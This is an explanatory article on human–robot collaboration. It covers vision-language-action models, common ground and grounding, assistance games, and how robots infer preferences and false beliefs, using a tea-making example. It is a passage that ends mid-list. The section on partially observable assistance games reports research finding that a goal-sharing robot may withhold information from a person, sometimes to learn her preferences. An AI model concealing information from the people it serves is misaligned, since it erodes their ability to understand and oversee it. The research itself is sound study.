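# What humans and robots must both understand to work together safely

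## Robots, joint tasks and common ground

In human–robot collaboration, a person and a robot each do part of a task and adjust to each other to reach a shared result. Researchers draw on robotics, psychology and the philosophy of language, because a robot that can carry out an instruction may still be a poor partner. For example, it might bring the cup someone asked for at the wrong moment, or hand it over in a way that burns them.

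The robots discussed here are embodied agents, meaning AI systems that sense and act in a physical or simulated space through a body. Papers differ in what they include. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) counts on-screen avatars and smart glasses as well as robots, but excludes machines that an operator steers or that follow a fixed programme. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 86 studies of robots that use language models, also accepts simulated bodies in virtual or augmented reality, although the ISO standard it cites covers only mechanisms with actuators (motors or similar devices). A finding about "embodied agents" may therefore come from a study with no physical objects that could hurt someone or break.

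### From an instruction to a movement

Many current robots that follow spoken or typed instructions are built on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. Training on material from the internet enables such a model to recognise a mug and describe how people make tea, but it cannot control a robot's motors.

One remedy is to train the model further until it outputs movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a model as a policy $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, a rule that gives an agent's action for each state or history of observations. The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of the camera images, the words of the instruction and readings of the robot's own posture. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk", a short run of future motor commands. Chunks help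 because large models compute only a few times a second, while an arm needs commands tens of times a second. The largest version of RT-2, which introduced the term VLA in 2023, ran at one to three steps a second. The later model π0 computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and controls a robot at up to 50 commands a second. The developers measured these speeds on different hardware, so the figures give a range but can't be used to rank the models.

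The alternative is to split the work. A vision-language planner takes the scene and the request as input and writes an intermediate step, such as "pick up the blue mug", which a separately trained policy turns into motion. Kadam and Parsa write the whole system as a product of two policies, $\pi_{\text{high}}$ for the planner and $\pi_{\text{low}}$ for the policy that moves the arm.

The planner receives the instruction and all the camera images so far, and outputs the intermediate step, $z$. The low-level policy receives $z$, the current images and the posture readings, and outputs the chunk of motor commands. Only the planner receives the person's words. If she asks the robot to carry the mug slowly and the planner writes "carry mug to table", the low-level policy does not receive the word "slowly".

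Google DeepMind's robots show the split in practice. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a VLA together with a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which talks with people, works out the steps, calls the VLA and tracks progress. In the company's own test, reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the planner sorted video frames into five bands of task completion and chose the right band 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 20% if the bands were equally common, so the planner can track progress to some extent, but it often misjudges how far along a job is. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the developers had trained the model specifically for every task in the launch video. Google DeepMind has since announced a newer VLA, which *Gemini Robotics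 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

A general-purpose language model can also do the planning. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated housework contest, mainly uses a learned VLA but assigns 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that the VLA could not.

### Making tea

A person and a household robot agree to make tea and serve it to a guest. The *goal* is the end state the task is meant to bring about, in this case a drinkable cup of tea on the table in front of the guest. Both partners accept this goal, but a joint plan requires much more than that.

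A *preference* is a person's ranking of the ways to reach a goal and of their side effects. For example, someone making tea for a guest might rather wait for a pot to steep than drop a teabag in a mug, and might mind leaving a ring on the wooden table more than serving the tea late. All of these options meet the goal of giving the guest tea.

The *situation*, which roboticists also call the world state, is the current state of the surroundings, objects and people that matter to the task. For example, the kettle has just boiled, the milk is nearly gone, and the guest has left a bag on the floor between the kitchen and the table.

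An *ability* is what a partner can do reliably under present conditions. The robot carries an empty mug without trouble but spills a full one on a wet floor. Watching it carry empty mugs all week teaches a person little about whether it can carry a full one.

A *mental model* is the internal picture of the task, the surroundings and the other partner that a partner uses to predict and decide. The person's model includes an expectation that the robot will wait for a word from her before it pours. A robot has a stored or learned equivalent, such as a record of which steps are complete, an estimate of where the mugs stand, or regularities in the weights of a trained network. This model may contain nothing about the person. Fung and colleagues propose, as a direction for research, that agents should learn the "mental world model" of their users. Saying that a robot "knows" or "expects" something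 is shorthand for saying that its model contains that information and its actions depend on it.

A *divergence* is any difference between the partners' mental models, whether or not it does harm. For example, the robot may believe the milk container is full when the person doesn't, which does no harm if nobody takes milk. A *misalignment* is a divergence, or an error both partners share, that makes their joint behaviour worse by the person's own standards. For example, both may wrongly believe that a guest takes sugar and serve him a cup he doesn't drink.

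### What both know, and what both know that both know

Two partners could believe the same things about the kitchen and still get in each other's way, because each acts partly on what it expects the other to do. *Common ground* is what the partners in a joint task accept as true and believe each other to accept.

*Common Ground* (Clark, 2025), an encyclopedia article by the psychologist Herbert Clark, traces the history of the idea. In 1960, Thomas Schelling posed a puzzle in which two people win a prize if both name "heads" or both name "tails", so each needs some signal that they mutually recognise. David Lewis argued in 1969 that an agreement can serve this purpose. If two people agree to meet, for example, they have a basis for treating the time and place as common knowledge. Robert Stalnaker applied the idea to ordinary conversation in 1978. On his account, speakers presuppose whatever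 they take to be common ground, and each new utterance updates the common ground. (Speakers can be wrong about what is common ground, and this mistake is easy to make with a robot.) Clark defines common ground as the sum of what a set of people commonly know, believe, assume and perceive, and he treats it as a property of the set, not of any one member.

Suppose a person has poured a mug of tea and left it on the kitchen counter. She knows it is hot, and so does the robot, which has a temperature sensor in its gripper, but neither has any sign that the other knows. The robot picks up the mug and she reaches for it. Because the robot models her as unaware of the heat, it keeps its grip and draws the mug back. She assumes that a machine cannot feel heat and will push the hot side into her palm, so she grabs for the handle. They pull against each other over scalding tea, even though their beliefs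 about the mug itself are correct.

Suppose instead that the robot says "this is hot" and she answers "I know". Neither learns anything new about the mug, but the robot can now let go when she takes the handle, she can expect it to offer the handle, and each can count on the other to expect this.

Game theorists often use "mutual knowledge" for a fact that everyone knows, and "common knowledge" for a fact that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Clark, however, uses both terms for the second kind.

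The layers raise a difficulty of their own. Written out, the first layer for two partners contains two statements (she knows, the robot knows), the next contains four, then eight, then sixteen. With $n$ partners and $k$ layers the total is $n + n^2 + \dots + n^k$. Four layers make 30 statements for two partners, 120 for three and more than 11,000 for ten, and Clark concludes that nobody keeps such a list in mind. Lewis's solution was to look at the evidence instead. A fact is common ground if there is some basis, say the spoken warning, such that

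- each partner has the information that the basis holds,
- the basis indicates to each that both have this information, and
- the basis indicates to each that the fact is true.

This is finite and fits ordinary life, although theorists dispute whether real partners ever have common knowledge in the strict sense. Between two people, steam rising from the mug would work as well as a warning, because each can see the other looking at it. With a robot, the middle condition is the one likely to fail. The person can see from the steam that the tea is hot, but not whether the robot's camera has registered the steam.

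Clark also distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences that partners have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from membership of the same group, such as dentists or San Franciscans. He argues that chatbots are short of both, because they have no biography and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. He bases this argument on the nature of such systems and not on an experiment. A household robot could in principle do better, because it is present for some of the same events as its users, but it would have to remember them. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs act only on current input. A few systems add a memory. One of them, MemER, stores selected video frames so that it can handle tasks that need several minutes of recall, which is long enough for a task such as making a pot of tea.

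### How partners add to their common ground

Common ground has to grow as the task goes on. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of extending it *grounding*, and divide each contribution into two phases. One partner puts something forward in the presentation phase, and the other gives evidence of having understood it in the acceptance phase. In one recorded conversation they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On their account, he has not managed to ask his question until she has cleared up what it was.

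By the end of a presentation, the listener may have failed to notice it, noticed only that something was said, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. The same levels apply to a robot. If a person says "take the blue one through", the microphone may miss it, the speech system may garble it, or the planner may receive every word but choose the blue teapot instead of the blue mug she meant. The person needs to know which of these happened so that she can choose the right repair, such as speaking louder or pointing to the mug.

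Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence is most often an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, or unbroken attention. The relevant next turn saves the partners from acknowledging acknowledgements forever. If the robot answers the request by moving to the blue mug, that movement shows how it interpreted the words and also advances the task.

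How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what is at stake. They continue once they mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Gossip needs little evidence, but callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit, repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. In the kitchen, a nod is enough for "any of those mugs", while "don't touch the pot, the lid is loose" needs confirmation closer to the callers' repetition. Partners may also require different amounts of evidence. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps checking that his five-year-old has followed an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

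All this evidence comes from conversations between people, and it applies only partly to robots. People talking face to face can see what their partner is looking at, but a camera lens shows much less about where a robot is looking. A person who waits too long before answering seems to have dropped out of the conversation, and a robot that halts while its model computes can wrongly give the same impression. Hansen and Xu list the removal of such "stop-and-think" pauses among their planner's improvements.

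An "okay" is also weaker evidence when it comes from a robot that uses one model to plan and speak and another to move. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), which tested a robot model of this kind, found a mismatch between the planner and the part that executes its plans. The study examined the robot's internals, not how people react to them, but it gives a person reason to trust what the arm starts to do over what the robot said it would do.

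### Why a body matters

A speaker who notices a misunderstanding can usually say the thing again, but some physical actions, such as pouring water, can't easily be undone. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a failed action may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. Some actions therefore require grounding beforehand, whereas in conversation it could wait until afterwards.

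There is also less time for it, because the kitchen keeps changing while the robot senses and computes, and a sensible target can be out of date by the time the arm gets there. Planning commands in chunks adds to the delay. In one widely applicable method that Kadam and Parsa describe, the model plans the next chunk while the current one runs, and holds fixed the commands that will run before the new chunk is ready. If the person calls out "not that one" during this time, her correction cannot change those commands, and only a separate stop function could interrupt them. Some delay is tolerable with the right design. One navigation system, which runs a large model on a remote computer and a small corrective model on the robot, can handle lags of up to six seconds. Among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials. The other 15% may include runs in which it never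 arrived, so the collision rate may be lower than 15%. However, moving past strangers is easier for a robot than handing one of them a hot drink.

Both partners work under *partial observability*, meaning that each senses only part of the situation, but they miss different parts. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image shows a mug's shape but leaves its weight and slipperiness uncertain. The robot's own arm may also block its view as it reaches. The person can usually tell whether a pot is full by lifting it, but she cannot see the robot's position estimate. If the gripper closes on air, the estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable or the movement late, and these look much the same to her.

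Humans and robots also have different limbs. Recognising a cup is not enough to know how to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. The person might show the robot how she holds the teapot, with two fingers through the handle and a thumb on the lid. Anyone with a hand could follow this demonstration, but a robot with a two-pronged gripper cannot copy it because it has no thumb.

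## Why an agreed goal is not enough

A person and a robot who both want tea on the table in front of a guest have settled very little about what either will do next. The robot could pour now or wait, hand her the mug or set it down, and walk in front of her or behind. The goal leaves all of this open, which gives a short argument:

1. An agent chooses an action from its goal together with its preferences, its beliefs about the situation, its beliefs about each partner's abilities, and its prediction of what its partner will do.
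2. Partners can agree on the goal and differ in any of the rest.
3. The result of a joint task depends on both partners' actions, and two actions that each make sense alone can clash.

Partners who share only the goal can therefore choose conflicting actions. How often they do so depends on the task and can't be deduced from the premises alone.

### Testing the premises

People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their goals, so someone with a clear goal can still fail if those beliefs are wrong. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), 12 people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. On a seven-point scale of agreement, they gave "I understood how to complete the task" an average of 6.42 and "I didn't crash" an average of 1.17. They knew where to land but appeared to play as though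 gravity were weaker than it was. The study was small and used a computer game, but people are at least as likely to have wrong expectations about how a robot arm moves.

The premise holds in a weaker form for the many robots that arguably have no separate goals, beliefs and predictions to combine. A VLA turns images and words directly into motor commands, but those commands still vary with what the camera shows and with what the network has learned about which grips work. Even a robot with no model of the person acts as though some prediction about her were true. If it plans a path through the spot where she is standing, it is acting as though she will have moved. However, nobody can inspect such a robot to find out whether it "thinks" she knows the tea is hot.

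Partners can differ in these other inputs because they have different sensors, bodies and histories. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a case in which a person and a robot have identical interests, since both receive the same payoff from each pair of actions. The robot knows the true payoffs, but the person may be wrong about them. If both knew the payoffs, they would choose the best pair of actions in every round, but a person who is wrong about them may choose a different action.

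Teammates can grow alike, but this doesn't show that an agreed goal is enough. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) describes how teams build shared mental models through training, briefings and repeated work together, so these teammates share much more than a goal.

Many differences between partners' plans never lead to a clash. If the robot fetches biscuits while the person stirs the tea, each can be badly wrong about the other's plans without any harm. Clashes become more likely the more one partner's action depends on the other's.

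Partners can also clash when they agree on everything except who will do what. Suppose a person and a robot have the same goal, preferences, and beliefs about the kitchen and each other's abilities. It would be equally good for the person to pour and the robot to carry, or the other way around. If each picks a plan at random, half the time they will both reach for the kettle or both wait to carry. Each therefore needs to predict what the other will do, and they can't get that prediction from their goal, preferences or beliefs about the kitchen and each other's abilities.

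The argument also assumes that the partners share a goal, which may be false. The IEEE RO-MAN workshop *M.I.L.E* (2026) notes that research on human–robot interaction has traditionally assumed a shared goal and a willingness to cooperate. Partners whose goals conflict have a further problem besides those described here.

### Could a detailed enough goal contain the rest?

Perhaps these partners never properly agreed on the goal. If they had agreed on "tea in front of the guest, steeped in a pot, with no ring on the table and nobody scalded", they would have avoided much of the trouble.

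This objection holds for preferences. The line between the goal and preferences is a matter of convenience, and many formal models combine both in a single reward function, which scores every outcome. Separating them is still useful because people usually state the goal but not their preferences.

Adding conditions to an agreed goal does not remove the robot's need for correct beliefs about the situation. Suppose the goal includes the clause "hand her the mug only if she knows it is hot". The robot still has to find out whether she knows. Each new condition gives it one more thing to check, and the facts can change after the agreement. Similarly, "carry the mug by the quickest route on which you won't spill it" is useless to a robot that wrongly estimates when the mug will spill.

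The partners could go further and agree on a complete joint policy, which gives each of them an action for every possible history of observations. This would remove the clash over the kettle if both followed it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses such policies and concludes that programming both partners to follow one is "clearly infeasible in reality". A person cannot memorise such a policy, and it would still depend on observations that only one partner makes. Calling all of this "the goal" would not help either, because a designer would still have to work out which part of the goal the robot had missed.

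### A hot mug in numbers

One wrong belief can do a lot of damage even when a person and a robot agree on everything else. Suppose the robot is holding a mug of hot tea. Handing it to the person is worth 10 points if she knows it is hot, because she will take the handle, and −40 if she doesn't, because she may burn herself. Setting it down on the counter is worth 6 either way. She and the robot agree on all three values, so they share their preferences as well as the goal.

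Let $p$ be the probability that she knows the tea is hot. The expected value of handing it over is

$$10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40,$$

which is greater than 6 only if $p$ is above 0.92. Suppose the robot assumes that $p$ is 0.98, perhaps because she made the last few mugs herself. It expects handing over to be worth 9, so it does so. If she in fact knows only half the time, the expected result is −15, which is 21 points worse than setting the mug down. The robot has chosen correctly given its belief, and a better statement of what she wants would not have helped it.

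Other inputs, such as the person's preferences, can also change the decision. Suppose the robot believes that $p$ is 0.94. With the values above, handing over the mug is worth 7, so the robot should do it. If the person minds a scald more and values it at −90, handing over the mug at the same $p$ is worth only 4, so the robot should set it down.

The robot's ability matters too. Suppose the robot keeps a full mug level with probability 0.95, she knows the tea is hot with probability 0.95, and these are independent. Each probability is above the threshold of 0.92, but the probability that both conditions hold is only about 0.90. If a spill on her hand also loses 40 points, handing her the mug is worth about 5.1 points, less than setting it down. A robot that checked each condition separately would wrongly hand her the mug.

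She also needs to predict what the robot will do. If she knows the tea is hot but expects the robot to put it on the counter, her hand won't be ready to take it when the gripper opens.

### Two incomplete pictures and two predictions

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formally describes partners in this position. The task context, $c^{GT}$ (for "ground truth"), contains everything they need to know about the task, the surroundings and each partner's abilities and preferences in order to finish the task to both partners' satisfaction. Neither partner has all of it. The robot starts with its own version, $c_0^R$, and the person with hers, $c_0^H$.

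Each partner's mental model combines its version of the context with a way of making decisions, and produces two policies. The robot's model produces the policy it will follow, $\pi^R$, and a prediction of hers, $\pi^{R(H)}$. Her model produces $\pi^H$ and a prediction of the robot's policy, $\pi^{H(R)}$. If $d$ measures how far apart two policies are, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the partners are aligned when

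$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H) < \varepsilon.$$

Together, the two conditions mean that the person and the robot each predict the other well enough. Suppose the robot knows that the kettle is empty and the person doesn't. She expects it to pour, but it turns towards the tap, so the first distance, between her prediction and the robot's action, is large. Both conditions are necessary because prediction can be one-sided. After a week of watching, she may predict the robot well while it still cannot predict when she will step back.

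Earlier methods usually treated one partner as the expert and corrected the other. Moorman and colleagues drop that assumption and propose that the partners close the gap by exchanging missing facts in conversation. They also propose an experiment in which a person and a robot organise a dinner party. They report no results, so there is no evidence yet from people to support the framework.

The definition also counts some poor teamwork as alignment. She may predict with complete confidence that the robot will put the wet mug on the bare wood, because it does so every day even though she hates it. The robot may predict just as well that she will sigh and wipe the table. Both distances are then zero, but by her standards the partners are misaligned. The task context includes her preference, but the test for alignment only compares predictions with actions, so her dislike of the actions doesn't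 affect the result.

Partners can also predict each other perfectly while sharing an error, as when both wrongly believe that the guest takes sugar.

Moorman and colleagues guard against part of this by treating accuracy and alignment as separate research questions. They plan to measure alignment by counting the facts that would have to be edited for the person's set to match the robot's, and accuracy by counting those that would have to be edited for it to match the ground truth. If both partners lack only the same one fact, the alignment count is zero and the accuracy count is one. However, the planned experiment gives each partner correct but incomplete facts, so it would not test partners who start out with the same false belief.

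Good prediction is also not enough for common ground, because each partner could predict the other correctly without realising that the other can do the same.

### Assistance games

The best-known formal model of a robot helping a person takes a narrower view of what the two may fail to share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers usually call it an *assistance game*. It consists of

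- a set of world states, $s$,
- a set of actions for the human, $a^H$, and another for the robot, $a^R$,
- a rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions,
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, in which the parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants,
- a prior probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

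Only the person observes $\theta$. At each step, she and the robot both observe the current state and act, and each sees what the other did. They share a single reward, the person's, so the robot gains nothing by pursuing anything else. Because the robot doesn't know $\theta$, it has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 on her turn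 but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

So her best action depends on how she expects the robot to interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what policy it thinks she is following. Making one of each means that she values the two exactly equally if she is ignoring the robot, but only about equally if she is teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. Demonstrations chosen to be informative gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than efficient ones did, but an algorithm played the person, so the result is weak evidence about how real people teach.

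The basic game covers preferences and part of the prediction problem. It excludes differences in what the partners believe about the situation, because both observe the state, so $p$ would always be 1 in the hot-tea example. It also excludes a partner who is wrong about what an action will do, because the best policies rely on the true $T$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for later the problem of who takes the kettle, where several pairs of policies are equally good.

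These exclusions make the mathematics manageable. Since $\theta$ is the only private information, the two-player game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, and the robot only has to track the state and its own belief about $\theta$. However, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up, points out that the reduction gives the best answer only if the person always picks the best action. Recent theory mostly keeps the same focus. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), what the person wants can change from round to round, but it is still what she knows and the assistant does not.

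Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the case where neither partner sees the whole state. They give each partner its own set of possible observations and a rule for how likely each one is. The robot may know from its gripper that the mug is hot, while she sees only the outside. Because both can hold private information, the simplification no longer works. Finding the best pair of policies becomes NEXP-hard, so in the worst case the computing time grows far too fast for all but small problems.

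A robot that fully shares her goals should sometimes hide information from her, even when another action would have the same effect on the world and hide nothing. Suppose a robot that can't speak detects that the milk is sour. It can put the carton back with the label facing her or facing the wall. If they have a convention that a hidden label means bad milk, turning the label to the wall keeps her from seeing the date but lets her know the milk is sour, which is more important. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of policies for her and the robot in which the robot's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what she observes, but this pair may rely on a convention that people would find unnatural.

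A helpful robot may have two further reasons to hide information from a person. It may do so to see how she chooses without the information, which reveals her preferences, or to make her decision easier when full information would lead her to make more mistakes. The evidence for both reasons is proofs and a computational model, with no human participants.

The most useful result for a person in a kitchen may be that she can form calibrated beliefs about the situation if she knows the robot's policy and the rules of the game, even when the robot hides things. ("Calibrated" means that what she considers 70% likely happens 70% of the time.) Her beliefs about her surroundings can therefore depend on how well she understands the robot. For example, a robot might turn a mug's handle towards her only when the mug is hot. She can tell from the handle whether the mug is hot only if she knows that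 rule.

### Preferences and false beliefs can look the same

A robot that doesn't know what its partner wants or believes might try to work out both by watching her. Suppose she puts a wet mug on a bare wooden table. She may not mind water rings, or she may mind them but believe the mug is dry. If both explanations make the action equally likely, seeing it doesn't help the robot choose between them. In the first case the robot can put wet mugs on the table too, but in the second it should fetch a coaster.

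The standard mathematics of inferring preferences, called inverse reinforcement learning, shows where the two become tangled. Reddy and colleagues start from a common model in which a person in state $s$ picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

$Q$ is the value she expects from the action. It depends on the reward $R$, the next state $s'$ she expects under the rule $T$, and the value $V$ of continuing from there, discounted by $\gamma$. Her actions give evidence only about $Q$, which combines what she wants with what she thinks will happen. Earlier methods assumed $T$ was the true rule, so they treated any consistent mistake in her beliefs as evidence about what she wants.

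Reddy and colleagues reverse the order. They first watch a person do tasks with known rewards and look for the beliefs about $T$ that would make her actions close to optimal. They then use those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, where an artificial user had false beliefs about how its moves worked, the standard method learned the wrong rewards, while their method learned accurate ones.

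In the Lunar Lander study, the method estimated that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The computer used this estimate to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the thrusters that would take the craft there. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

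These results don't prove that the method identified what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might understand the real physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough, which would produce similar play. They also found that several sets of beliefs often explain the same actions. With only one training task, for example, anything a person does can be explained by a belief that every action will take her straight to the target. Using several tasks reduces the problem, but the person's goal in each must already be known, and a household robot rarely has that information.

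Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of watching can remove the difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all her reasoning, including her biases and errors. (This $p$ is not the probability in the tea example.) An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

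Three extreme explanations can fit the same behaviour. A person may want nothing and act purely out of habit, she may want exactly what she does at each moment and pursue it perfectly, or she may want the opposite and fail perfectly. All three predict every action correctly, so even knowing what she would do in every situation would not show which one is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The extreme explanations are among the shortest because each needs little beyond the policy itself, whereas a realistic account of a person's wants and biases is long. An account that reverses both her wants and her planning is about as short as the realistic one. This part of their case is less rigorous than the one-line proof, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring length.

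Robots can still learn what people want under this result if they start from assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. Reddy and colleagues assume that people act nearly optimally given what they believe. Asking the person is often the best remedy, but the answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if the robot can assume it is honest and informed.

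Some systems infer goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for the probability of each combination of goal and beliefs given a person's actions. To make the calculation practical, it assumes that the person knows the true state of her surroundings, which rules out the false beliefs that matter here. *MindHelper* (2026), a simulated test, includes false beliefs. A robot must decide whether a character has a false belief or an unstated goal, and whether that is stopping him from finishing his task. In one scene, David looks for an apple where it no longer is, and the robot brings it to him from the refrigerator. This scene is easier than the wet mug because a fruitless search strongly suggests that someone's belief is wrong.

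### Competing lists of what partners must share

Researchers disagree about how to divide up what partners need to share. In August 2026 Dana Kulić, a roboticist at Monash University, and colleagues published "Human-robot teams depend on alignment" in *Nature Electronics*. According to CSIRO (2026), the Australian research agency that co-produced the article, they define alignment as a shared and current understanding of each teammate's capabilities and limits, the task and situation, and their roles and timing. The definition does not include preferences, although CSIRO adds that robots may need to take account of a person's priorities and workload. The article's main addition is that partners aligned at the start of a job may not be aligned an hour later, because robots' abilities vary with context and conditions change.

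*Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that an AI agent should align with human intentions, the way the environment behaves, and its own constraints, such as limits on time and money. None of these requires the person to understand anything about the agent, so a robot could meet all three while the person working with it has no idea that its battery is about to run out. The supporting experiments used a simulated shopping website, where a misunderstanding can waste money but not cause physical injury.

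*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) builds on Clark's work and sorts common ground by source instead of subject. It considers when partners came to share something (before the task, during it, or in the present moment) and what the sharing rests on, such as perception, joint action, a remembered history, common sense, facts, procedures, norms or culture. In the paper's example, an operator and a software agent are monitoring an airspace. The agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possible threat, but the operator orders it to patrol. She may know that someone else is already dealing with the threat, or she may not have seen it. The agent should respond very differently in these two cases, even though the order is the same.

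The table sets these lists beside the inputs in the opening argument.

| Input to an action | CSIRO, on Kulić's article | Yang and colleagues | Wray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Outside the definition, but mentioned as priorities | Part of human intentions | Partly covered by norms |
| Situation | Task and situation | How the environment behaves | Perception, current state and events so far |
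| Abilities | Capabilities and limits of each teammate | The agent's budgets only | Which joint actions are available |
| Prediction of the partner | Roles and timing | No separate item | Procedures, and a model of what the teammate knows |

Wray and colleagues also rank the gaps by urgency. The most serious, in their view, are weak common ground at the start of a task and differences in how people and machines perceive. They based the rankings on their experience, consultation with other experts and documents such as procurement requirements, not on measured failures. They also assumed military operators who have trained for the job, which is why they ranked cultural differences low. Norms and culture probably matter more for a household robot, because it works with people who haven't trained with it, and a guest may not even share the host's idea of when tea is ready.

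A newer list, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), includes authority, such as whether a person must approve a restart after a failure. Authority deserves separate attention, even though it could count as part of a role. If the host says "pour" and the guest says "stop", the robot may understand both instructions and still not know whom to obey.

A reasonable test for any item is whether changing it alone can turn a good joint action into a bad one. Preferences, the situation, abilities, predictions and authority all pass this test in the tea example, but that doesn't show how often each goes wrong between people and real robots. According to CSIRO, Kulić and colleagues see measuring this, and how much alignment different tasks need, as an important next step. They also warn that more communication is not always better, since a robot that reported everything on these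 lists would leave its partner little attention for making the tea.

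## How the person wants the task done

Someone who asks a robot to tidy the kitchen leaves out most of the details of the job. These details are of several kinds, and the robot should treat each kind differently when it runs into a problem.

Her goal is a kitchen with clear worktops, clean dishes and everything put away. She may also prefer to keep the mugs on the open shelf, but accept the cupboard when the shelf is full.

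A *habit* is something a person does regularly, whether or not she cares about it. For example, she might leave the frying pan in the sink most nights because she is tired. A robot that copied this habit would leave the pan there too, even though she would be delighted to find it washed.

A *constraint* is a limit that she won't trade for convenience. Her grandmother's teapot never goes in the dishwasher, however many dishes are waiting.

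*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines *values* as desirable end states or ways of behaving that guide a person across situations and matter to her in different degrees. Moral values, such as privacy, concern how people ought to treat each other. Privacy is a reason for the robot not to read the letters on the kitchen table, and it applies equally when the robot dusts the study. In this scheme, goals are what a person's values lead her to pursue in a particular task, and preferences rank the options according to her values and goals. The scheme leaves out habits and constraints, but a robot needs those concepts too, to know when not to copy someone and when not to compromise.

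Three tests help when it is unclear whether a person's way of doing a task is a habit, a constraint or the result of a value. If she wouldn't mind the robot doing the task another way, it is only a habit. If she would refuse any other way, however much trouble it saved, it is a constraint. If her reason also applies to quite different tasks, it probably comes from a value.

Suppose she always washes apples before eating them, and one day the tap is broken. If washing is a habit or a mild preference, the robot can serve an unwashed apple. If it is a constraint, perhaps because someone in the house has a weak immune system, the robot should serve something else. Her behaviour up to that day would look the same in both cases, so the robot could not have learned the difference by watching her. (Her beliefs may be wrong as well, which causes the same trouble as the wet mug on the table.)

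### What an instruction leaves unsaid

People leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, trace this idea to the philosopher Paul Grice and the linguist George Zipf, and give the example of an agent told to "prepare an apple". The agent has to decide whether to wash the apple, whether to cut it and where to put it. A housemate of ten years would know from experience. The person may speak just as briefly to a robot that arrived last week and has none of that history.

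The robot can look for the missing details in several places:

- *Demonstrations* show a whole way of doing the job, including parts that she would never think to mention. They also include accidents, such as which hand she used.
- *Past choices* cost her no extra effort, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what else she could have done. If the shelf was full on Tuesday, putting the mugs in the cupboard says little about where she likes them.
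- *Corrections* show that she would like something better than what the robot did or proposed. However, "not there" doesn't say where, and a correction may come after the glass has broken.
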